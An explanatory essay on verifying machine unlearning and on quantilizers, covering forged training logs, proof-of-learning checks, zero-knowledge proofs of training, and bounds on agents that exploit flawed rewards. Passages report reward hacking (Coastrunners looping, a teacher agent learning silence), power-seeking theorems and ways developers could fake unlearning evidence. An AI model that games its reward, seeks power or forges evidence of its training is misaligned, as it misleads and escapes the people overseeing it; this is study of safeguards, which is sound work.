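1. Under the looser definition, the hospital's model has unlearned Ada's file if training without the file could have produced the same weights, or very nearly the same.
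2. Training can reach the same weights with her file and without it.
3. The same model can therefore count as having unlearned the file and as not having unlearned it. The hospital could change nothing and still meet the definition, so the weights cannot prove unlearning.
4. A log of the training run does not settle the matter either. The hospital could keep every saved version of the model and replace the batches in the log with others that would have produced the same updates.
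5. Unlearning is therefore a property of the algorithm, and the hospital needs evidence of which algorithm it ran.

The second premise relies on each training step using an average over a batch of examples. Different batches can move the weights by almost the same amount, just as many different groups of ten people have an average age of 42. Averages over larger batches also vary less, so two large batches from the same population tend to give similar updates. Thudi and colleagues prove that the match can be as close as anyone likes if the developer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data. In experiments on a small network that reads handwritten digits, they found substitute batches whose updates differed from the originals by about 10⁻⁶.

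If two people hold identical training data, nobody can tell from the model whose copy it was trained on.

### How rare the coincidences are

Later researchers have mostly disputed the second premise. Computers round their results, and different processors add numbers in different orders, so a faithful replay of a training step can differ slightly from the original. A checker has to tolerate errors of that size, and a substituted batch goes undetected only if its mismatch is no larger.

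Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both the error in honest replays and the mismatch produced by false logs. For a similar digit-reading network, honest replays on the same type of graphics processor differed by about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the mismatch that Thudi and colleagues had considered small. When a false log had to replace every record in a batch, the mismatch at standard precision was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. Deletion requests often concern a single record. When only one record had to be replaced, some mismatches were close to honest error, while others were nearly 100,000 times larger. Since a record normally comes up once in every pass through the data, a false log would have to pass the check at each of those steps.

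Deciding how much error to tolerate can be hard. In one of Suliman and colleagues' tests, replaying an honest run on a different type of processor produced errors of 10⁻⁶, so a checker who allowed only 10⁻⁸ would have rejected it. Baluta and colleagues had argued for allowing no error at all, but this requires the original hardware, software and random seeds.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives an upper limit on the share of all possible records that would produce an update within a small tolerance ε of a given record's update. For linear regression with d features, this limit is proportional to ε^d, so with ten features, halving the tolerance makes the limit 1,024 times smaller. For a broad class of smooth models, the exponent is (d − r)/2, where r is roughly the number of ways to change a record that barely affect the update. A record drawn at random is therefore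 very unlikely to produce nearly the same update.

Dixit and colleagues accept that a dishonest developer could construct a match deliberately instead of drawing records at random. They argue that constructed records would look unlike real data, so statistical tests could in principle expose them. They prove that matches are rare, under assumptions about the model and the data, but they only propose the detection method.

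These replies weaken the fourth step of the argument most, because a detailed log that a checker can replay precisely is real evidence, though not proof. The third step still holds, because someone who has only the final weights has no training steps to replay. She also can't check the weights against a single correct answer, since an honest retraining with a different random seed would produce different weights.

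The conclusion about algorithms does not depend on coincidences, because the equation for exact unlearning compares the probabilities of many possible models, and the hospital's model is a single draw. But Thudi and colleagues go too far when they write that their result invalidates all existing approximate methods. If a method's designers have proved that it satisfies the version with ε and δ, the guarantee holds as long as the developer really ran that method. Thudi and colleagues also state this condition for "certified" methods.

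Outputs can show that unlearning has failed, for example if the model still recites a long passage that appeared only in Ada's file, but they are much weaker evidence that it has succeeded. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes ways to make a model's outputs suggest that it has unlearned data without the corresponding change inside the model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares eleven methods and finds none that forgets well, keeps the model useful, resists membership inference and also gives users evidence they can check. It proposes further training to create a gap between deleted and retained records that an auditor with internal access can measure. But a developer could presumably create this gap without removing the influence of the deleted records.

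### Replaying parts of a training run

In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the batches used between them. A checker then reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results with the saved ones.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, make the developer publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. The checker later draws stretches at random, so the developer cannot prepare only the ones that the checker will examine. If the developer fabricated a fraction s of the stretches, k checks catch at least one with probability at least

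1 − (1 − s)^k.

With s = 10%, 30 checks find at least one false stretch 96% of the time. If only one stretch in 1,000 is false, they find it 3% of the time. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch a developer who skipped much of the training, but likely to miss the few steps that used Ada's file.

Nguyen and colleagues tested models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The spot checks took under 1.5 seconds per submission, but verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the checker also trained a reference model. The scheme relies on an honest checker and on draws the developer cannot predict.

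Two projects from September 2026 work with much larger models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model using software that fixes the order of every addition. Each training step gives exactly the same bits on several kinds of processor, so the checker need not tolerate any error. Anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary machine, and many volunteers together could cover the whole run, but steps that nobody has replayed must be taken on trust. The fixed order also slows some calculations, and the developer must publish the full dataset, which a hospital could not do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines a way to check training on private data by running the replay on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

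*Verde* (2025) uses the same kind of reproducible arithmetic to settle disputes between two companies hired to train the same model. A referee finds the first step where their results differ, narrows the disagreement to one operation and recomputes only that. The process takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary training, but less than ten times as much. The minimum is double because both companies do the whole job. The method fails if both companies cheat in the same way.

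*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a logging program that runs alongside training. At every update, the program adds fingerprints of the weights and data to a signed record, and it replays a random sample of updates. A checker can then use the record to test whether the developer used a particular piece of data. With logging, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This low overhead depends on the developer being unable to alter or imitate the logging program, which runs on the developer's own machines. The fingerprints match only exact text, so a search for Ada's file would miss a reworded copy.

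Confirming that a developer used certain data is easier than ruling out other data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) checks a developer's list of training data using models' tendency to temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen. But a model can show this overfitting for everything on the list and still have trained on something else, and Liu and Sharma note that such methods often miss undeclared additions.

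### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the hospital show that it ran a stated algorithm on a particular dataset without revealing the data or the model. The hospital first commits to the dataset and model by publishing a fingerprint of each, which it cannot later match to a different dataset or model. *ZKBoost* (2026) lists three requirements: an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, nobody can produce one without having a dataset and a model that the algorithm produces from it, and the proof reveals nothing else about either. The proof covers every step of training, unlike a spot check.

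Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system, proves that the developer trained the model using DP-SGD with the promised ε, which a statistical audit cannot do. But the method is slow, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving the full training of a large language model as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation. The table gives the reported resource requirements of five systems, including the one in that paper.

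| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | A DP-SGD training run | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | The calculations in fine-tuning | 13 billion | 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

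At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *VeriLoRA* (2025) handles a much larger model by proving a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original 13 billion fixed. The proof does not cover the training that produced those original weights, so Ada's file could have influenced them.

In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The developer cannot swap in another model or prepare for the chosen text. But the proof does not cover training, so the result is still a behavioural test and gives no direct evidence of the model's history. Their figure of 131 seconds is an estimate made by adding up the times for the main operations.

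For some simpler models, a proof doesn't have to cover the individual training steps. Bell and colleagues add a term to the training objective that gives it a single best set of weights. The developer then proves that the gradient is close to zero at its final weights, which shows that they are close to the best ones, however it found them.

All the proofs of training start from a dataset that the developer has committed to. Like earlier proofs of training, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that this dataset is authentic, and it excludes attacks in which the developer fabricates the data. A hospital could correctly prove that it trained on 49,999 files, none with Ada's name on it, even if one of them was a copy of her file under another patient's number. Thudi and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2021 and suggested that verified computation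 would need to be combined with restrictions on where the data came from.

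## Quantilization and its bound on expected cost

A quantilizer's guarantee has nearly the same mathematical form as pure differential privacy. It concerns how an agent chooses its actions, whereas differential privacy and machine unlearning concern what a training run does with its data.

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2015 paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The standard model of an ideal agent is an expected utility maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest expected value under its utility function. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only the money it makes, so it will choose the most profitable strategy even if that strategy crashes the market.

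Suppose a utility function is accurate for nearly everything people ordinarily do, but badly overrates a few strange actions. Someone who acts in ordinary ways will seldom run into these errors. A maximiser takes the available action with the highest score, which may well be one that the function overrates. A wider search makes this more likely. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples of this from earlier research. An agent playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk quickly grew large legs and fell over, because falling gave them a high speed.

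### The definition

A quantilizer needs a utility function U, a base distribution γ over actions, and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution could be, for example, the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. To find the top fraction q, we rank the actions from highest to lowest expected utility and go down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer then takes each action a with probability

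- Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if a lies wholly inside the top fraction
- Q(a) = whatever brings the total to 1, if a lies across the boundary
- Q(a) = 0, if a lies below it.

The "top 1%" therefore means the best actions that together make up 1% of the base probability, however many actions that is. If several actions tie at the boundary, Carey puts them in an arbitrary order, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the best action with nonzero base probability.

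### A worked example

In an invented example, a trading agent's base distribution is the behaviour of human traders. Its utility function is expected profit, and the hidden cost is harm that the utility function leaves out. Both are measured in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Utility | Hidden cost | Base probability | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a market crash and bet on it | 500 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
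| Spread a false rumour | 60 | 100 | 0.99% | 9.9% |
| Buy well-researched shares | 30 | 0 | 4% | 40% |
| Buy popular shares | 20 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Buy an index fund | 8 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Hold cash | 1 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Trade on a hunch | −10 | 2 | 15% | 0% |

The first three actions have a total base probability of 5%, so they all fall within the top 10% and the quantilizer gives each of them ten times its base probability. Buying popular shares falls only partly within the top 10% and gets the remaining 50%.

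Human traders make an average profit of $5,800 at a hidden cost of $2,400, for a net gain of about $3,500. The maximiser always causes the crash, which earns $500,000 and does $10 million of damage. The quantilizer makes $28,400 on average at a hidden cost of $20,400, for a net gain of $8,000. It still causes a crash once in every thousand decisions and spreads a false rumour about once in every ten.

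A smaller q can make the average result worse. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains only the crash and the rumour, and the average is a net loss of about $135,000. At q = 0.15, the net gain is $11,700, more than at q = 0.1. The designers cannot calculate the best q this way because they do not know the hidden costs. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents that learn from reward, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the related question of how to estimate the expected error and choose an acceptable level of risk.

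### The bound and its proof

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be any function that is never negative. Then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a, and therefore

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The first line follows from the definition, since actions inside the top fraction get exactly γ(a)/q and all others get at most that. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the second line. In the trading example, the bound on expected hidden cost is 10 × $2,390 = $23,900, and the actual figure is $20,400.

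To limit the probability of disaster, we can assign a cost of 1 to disastrous actions and 0 to all others, so that the expected cost equals the probability of disaster. If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in ten thousand. This bound holds however much utility the disastrous actions have, whereas a maximiser would always choose a disastrous action if it had the highest utility.

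The designers don't need to know which actions are disastrous, but the base distribution must rarely produce them. If it leads to disaster 2% of the time, the upper bound on the probability of disaster at q = 0.01 is 200%, which rules out nothing.

The bound also bears on an objection to satisficing, an older idea in which an agent accepts any action that is good enough. The objection is that building a maximiser and handing it the task might be good enough. MIRI's summary points out that a quantilizer will tend to avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would do it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most one time in ten thousand.

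A quantilizer can work from samples without listing every possible action. For q = 0.01, it can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution γ, score them, and pick one at random from the best ten. On average, an action a appears 1,000·γ(a) times among the draws, and each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being the final pick. So the quantilizer takes a with probability at most 100·γ(a), which satisfies the bound.

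### Why no other rule does better

Suppose the designers will accept up to 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, and they want this limit to hold for every cost function because they don't know the real one. Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all agents that meet this requirement.

The proof first shows that such an agent can't take any action with probability above γ(a)/q. If it did, its expected cost would exceed the limit under a cost function that assigns a cost only to that action. Under these maximum probabilities, the agent gets the most utility by giving the best action its maximum, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer is defined.

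An agent that always takes the same action gives it a probability of 1. If that action's base probability is one in a billion, the agent has multiplied it by a billion, and its expected cost can be up to a billion times that of the base distribution. Carey notes that this affects algorithms that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human demonstrations, since they too may settle on a single action. When the possible actions form a continuum, each one has a base probability of zero, and the possible loss has no limit.

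The theorem applies to designers who know nothing about the hidden costs. In the trading example, designers who knew enough to forbid crashes and rumours could remove both from the base distribution. The same quantilizer would then have a net gain of about $23,000 instead of $8,000.

### The likeness to differential privacy

The limit on each action also applies to every set S of actions:

Pr[quantilizer acts in S] ≤ e^(ln(1/q)) · Pr[base distribution acts in S].

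This is the inequality for pure differential privacy with ln(1/q) in place of ε. In other words, the max divergence of the quantilizer from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), which is 2.3 for q = 0.1 and 4.6 for q = 0.01. The proof of the cost bound is the same calculation that limits Ada's expected loss when she takes part in a study.

A quantilizer has to satisfy the inequality in only one direction, relative to one trusted distribution, whereas differential privacy requires it in both directions and for every pair of neighbouring datasets. In the trading example, people often hold cash and the quantilizer never does, so the ratio in the other direction is infinite. The bound still holds, because only actions that become more likely can raise the expected cost.

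Nobody can confirm either inequality by sampling, because violations may be too rare to appear in any finite test. Gilbert and McMillan showed this for pure differential privacy. For example, an agent might behave like a quantilizer with q = 0.01, except that it causes a disaster once in every 5,000 decisions on average. If the base probability of this disaster is one in a million, the agent multiplies it by 200, twice the factor the guarantee allows. Yet the agent has an 82% chance of causing no disasters in a test of 1,000 decisions.

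The tester also needs to know the base probabilities. A record of a million human decisions has about a 37% chance of containing no example of something people do one time in a million.

Sampling can still show that an agent breaks the rule, because a single action with zero probability under the base distribution is enough. Confirming that the agent obeys the rule requires examining how it chooses, to check that it draws from the base distribution and selects from the top fraction as the proof assumes.

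### When imitation or optimisation has the better guarantee

Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the designers left out can only make an action worse. Carey drops this assumption and divides an agent's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which they did not. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution D, and their average implicit reward is at least −k. The demonstrators may therefore make mistakes that the explicit reward doesn't capture, but these lower their performance by at most k on average. Carey then compares strategies by their worst performance over every implicit reward that fits these conditions.

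When the implicit reward never exceeds some limit c, a q-quantilizer's expected performance is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q.

Carey proves that in this case a quantilizer with a suitable q gives the best guarantee. If c = 0, as in Taylor's original version, the trading agent with q = 0.1 is guaranteed a net gain of at least $4,500, compared with $3,500 for pure imitation.

The guarantee weakens quickly if actions can also have hidden benefits. If an action could bring up to $5,000 of unmodelled benefit, the guarantee would fall to a loss of about $40,500. This is because the human traders' average hidden cost of $2,390 might combine frequent small benefits with a rare and very large harm, and the quantilizer could make that harm ten times as likely while losing the benefits.

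Suppose instead that hidden losses have a maximum size c but hidden benefits have no limit. Then one of the two extremes, optimising or imitating, always has the best possible guarantee. An optimiser, which always takes the action with the highest explicit reward, is guaranteed at least max U − c, and an imitator is guaranteed at least E_D[U] − k. If no trade could do more than $100,000 of hidden damage, the optimiser would be guaranteed at least $400,000 and would clearly be the better choice. If a trade could do $10 million of damage, imitation would be safer.

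If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some actions more often than the demonstrators do and others less often. The actions it takes more often might do enormous harm, and the actions it takes less often might bring enormous benefits that cancel out this harm in the demonstrations but would no longer do so under the new strategy.

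Quantilization therefore suits tasks where the designers have specified the benefits they want and may have missed only harms. This condition is hard to meet when an agent acts in the world at large.

### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent received an explicit reward that differed from the true measure of success.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Explicit reward | True measure of success |
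|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

In principle, a quantilizer for these tasks draws a whole way of playing from the human distribution. Carey had only recordings of people playing, so he ranked the recordings by explicit reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings, and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the explicit reward.

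The reinforcement learning agents exploited the explicit reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true measure every time.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 substantially outperformed imitation, but those with larger values of q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, which overstates these results.

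Only Video Pinball met the condition for the theoretical guarantee, because its implicit reward could never be above zero, but quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey suggests that practice might depart from the theory because the networks learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer. Small samples may have mattered a good deal, since the top 1% of the pinball recordings is about four games, compared with about 38 episodes for Hopper.

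### Related tests since 2019

No larger direct test of quantilizers appears to have followed. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Researchers still cite quantilizers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, lists them among designs meant to prevent agents from exploiting flawed rewards even when developers can't detect the bad behaviour during training.

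Researchers have studied a close relative of quantilization, best-of-N, much more than quantilization itself. A language model generates N responses, and a reward model, a second model trained to score them, picks the highest-scoring one. A response can be picked only if it is among the N draws, so best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. It therefore has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. By Taylor's theorem, that quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as best-of-N's. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves tighter guarantees on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal policy when the ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the original model is bounded.

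Best-of-N can still exploit errors in the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes this to reward models that are accurate only for typical responses, and tests a correction that lowers the scores of unusual ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies softer selection, which favours the top-scoring response but does not always choose it. It also proposes drawing the number of responses at random, so that developers can trade reward against distance from the original model with a single setting. It measures that distance by KL divergence, which is an average log-ratio, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest log-ratio. A limit on the average still allows a rare disaster to become many times more likely.

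*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) tested softer selection on models that control robots, with N = 75. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely and violated safety rules in 10.3%. The better settings raised safe completion by about eight or nine percentage points, while very soft selection lost most of this gain. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation". The formal bound doesn't usefully limit the violation rate here, because 75 times the unselected rate of 10.3% is far above 100%.

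Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data to decide how large the probability ratio may be. They start with a safe policy, records of its actions and any harm that followed, and a newer policy that scores better but may be unsafe. They estimate the new policy's harm before anyone runs it by weighting each record by how much more likely the new policy is to take that action. The method then sets a maximum ratio that keeps the expected harm below a level the user has chosen. They tested it on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the last task, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work.

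Their guarantee is more useful than a quantilizer's where it applies, because it limits the harm itself and not just the ratio of that harm to the base distribution's. But it covers only harms that the user can measure and that have a known maximum size, while a quantilizer's bound also covers harms that nobody has thought to measure.

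## How the quantilization bound depends on the base distribution

A quantilizer's bound covers harms that nobody has measured, but it limits them only relative to the harm in the base distribution. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer can cost up to 100 times as much as the base distribution, so a base cost of $1 per decision allows up to $100, and a base cost of $10,000 allows up to $1 million. Designers therefore need a base distribution they have good reason to trust, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from.

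It also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. *When to use quantilization* notes that changing q moves the agent along the best available trade-off between utility and guaranteed cost. Designers who can measure the utility but not the base cost cannot tell what guaranteed cost comes with a given q.

### Rare disasters in human behaviour

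Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 decisions by its traders, none of which caused a disaster. By the rule of three, the true disaster rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then cause a disaster in up to 3% of its decisions, and one with q = 0.001 in up to 30%. In general, with n disaster-free records, the upper limit on the quantilizer's disaster rate is about 3/(nq). To show that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster in at most one decision in a million, the bank would need 300 million disaster-free records, all from the conditions the quantilizer will face.

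These figures assume the worst case, in which every disastrous action scores well enough to reach the top fraction. A typing error that loses money would probably rank too low for a quantilizer to repeat it. Quantilization raises the probability of disasters that the utility function overrates, such as a profitable market crash, which are the ones the designers most wanted to avoid.

MIRI's summary adds that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In such settings, the expected harm under the base distribution may already be high. For example, surgeons' ordinary decisions sometimes kill patients, and few people would accept a robot surgeon if the only guarantee were that its patients would die at no more than ten times the rate of human surgeons' patients.

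### Repeated decisions

Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes N decisions and quantilizes each one separately, each choice can become up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular sequence of choices can become up to (1/q)^N times as likely. With q = 0.1 and N = 6, that factor is a million.

An agent can reach this limit. Suppose that cornering a market takes six steps, and that human traders take each step 10% of the time, independently of the others, so they complete all six one time in a million. If each step has the highest expected profit when its turn comes, it makes up the entire top 10% of actions, and the quantilizer takes it every time. The agent is then certain to corner the market, although human traders take each of the six steps fairly often.

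Harm does not compound like this if the harm from each decision depends on that decision alone. The total expected harm is then at most 1/q times the total for the base distribution. The risk of disaster still adds up over a long deployment. If people cause a disaster in one decision in a million, then over 10,000 decisions they have a 1% chance of causing at least one. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the chance could be 63%.

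Quantilizing whole plans avoids the exponential factor. The agent ranks complete six-step plans and draws from the top 10%, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely, and the chance of cornering the market is at most one in 100,000. The agent also gains less, because it makes one tenfold selection over the whole plan instead of one at each step. Matching the earlier amount of selection would require q = 0.000001, and a plan could then again become up to a million times as likely.

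A fixed plan cannot respond to surprises, so an agent in a changing world has to quantilize over policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to do this in a finite Markov decision process, where the unknown cost is a hidden penalty in the reward. The resulting policy can depend only on the current state, and a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it. Quantilizing over policies is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation in such a process, although the designers still have to supply the base policy.

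A quantilizer may also build or modify other agents, and *Embedded Agency* notes that it has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it does. As with handing a task to a maximiser, the bound helps only if people rarely do this. The bound gives much less protection if the base distribution is the daily work of software engineers, who routinely write optimisation programs.

### Learned imitations of people

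Nobody has a table of the exact probabilities of human actions. Developers can instead train a model to predict what people would do and use its predictions as the base distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that such a base policy is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. They study agents that stay close to it through a limit on KL divergence. For a policy P and a base policy B, this is

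KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/B(a)),

which is the average log-ratio over the actions that P takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A quantilizer can stay close to a model of human behaviour and still be far from how people behave. If people never take some action and a model gives it a probability of one in a million, the model is still an excellent predictor. A quantilizer that uses the model with q = 0.01 may take the action one time in 10,000. That probability is 100 times the model's, but its ratio to the human probability of zero is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for KL divergence, showing that the agent and the people can both be arbitrarily close to the model while the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

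Their main theorem shows that more training data does very little to solve this. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the human actions it has seen. The imitator gives each program a weight, which halves with each additional bit of length.

For any program that accurately predicts the people being imitated, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts whatever actions yield the highest possible reward. If the variant is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Past data cannot change that ratio, because the two programs have made the same predictions so far. When the event happens, the imitator gives reward-seeking a probability of roughly one in a million, even if the people would never do it.

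If the base distribution gives an agent a one-in-a-million chance of pursuing reward, a lifetime KL limit of 14 nats, or about 20 bits, would still let the agent pursue reward with certainty. A limit on the probability ratio gives a stronger guarantee. An agent that quantilizes once over its whole policy with q = 0.01 would pursue reward at most one time in 10,000. But if it quantilizes separate decisions with q = 0.1, the bound rules out nothing after six of them.

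The extra program length depends mainly on how simple the goal and the event are to describe, not on how much data the imitator has seen. A larger dataset includes more of the simple events, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

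In another experiment, an agent played a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base policy. The agent earned more reward the more positively a separate model scored the student's replies, and it had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering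 a student with silence. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that a model of people has not ruled out. It does not test the claim about unprecedented events, and Cohen and colleagues say their models were too weak to show the full failure. The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it should worry developers more as real predictors become more careful and open-minded.

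The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0, the imitator gives it 0. As long as the true description of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any KL limit or quantilizer's ratio limit relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the people.

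The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability is the chance that the agent asks a person for help. In theory, this chance shrinks towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such an imitator for language models. Where catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to endorse approximating one with several separately trained models unless there is a strong argument that those models cover all the relevant hypotheses.

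### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimiser?

One objection to quantilizers is that they amount to ordinary optimisers with log₂(1/q) bits of choice. An optimiser can imitate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by choosing the best of about 100 random draws, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. Conversely, if the base distribution gives each of the roughly one million plans that take 20 bits to write down a probability of about one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.000001 can always choose the best. On this view, short outputs do not make a powerful optimiser safe, because a short program typed into the right computer could do great harm.

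The second half of the comparison assumes that short plans are likely under the base distribution, but they need not be if the base is human behaviour. If people would carry out a harmful 20-bit plan only one time in a trillion, the same quantilizer would choose it at most one time in a million, whereas the 20-bit optimiser would always choose it if it scored highest. The base distribution can therefore make a short harmful plan unlikely, which a limit on output length cannot do. But much of the objection still applies to a learned base, because Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator gives simple behaviour extra weight in new situations.

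Measured in bits, a cautious quantilizer also performs little selection. If a task needs a plan that people would produce one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will produce it at most one time in ten million.

### Power-seeking

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises a different objection. Power here means roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can go left and die, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. In four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, the best outcome is a fruit, so an agent that chooses the best outcome stays alive.

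A quantilizer does the same if its base distribution gives each outcome probability 1/3 and q = 1/3. More generally, suppose one set of options contains n copies of another. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many rearrangements of a utility function's values make the quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. Staying switched on or gaining resources usually leaves more options open, so the quantilizer would favour these outcomes under most goals.

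Their proof for quantilizers requires a uniform base distribution, in which seizing a power station is as likely as making tea. MIRI replies to this kind of worry that a quantilizer is less likely to try to seize resources if the base distribution assigns a low probability to doing so. The bound limits such acts whatever the agent's goal.

This reply works for extreme acts but not for mild power-seeking. People often save money, cultivate allies and avoid dismissal, so a base distribution drawn from human behaviour contains plenty of such acts. A quantilizer can make them up to 1/q times as common, and the effects could accumulate over many decisions.

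### Best-of-n sampling from a language model

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses from a language model. The model is the base distribution, and no response becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the model.

The ratio for each response depends on its rank. Let u be the fraction of the model's responses that score lower, and assume there are no ties. The winner ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The probability density of the winner's rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since u is uniform under the original model, this is also the probability ratio. It reaches n for the very best responses and is close to zero for poor ones. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

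KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u over the winners is −1/n. When ties are possible, this figure is an upper bound, which Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits to Beirami and colleagues.

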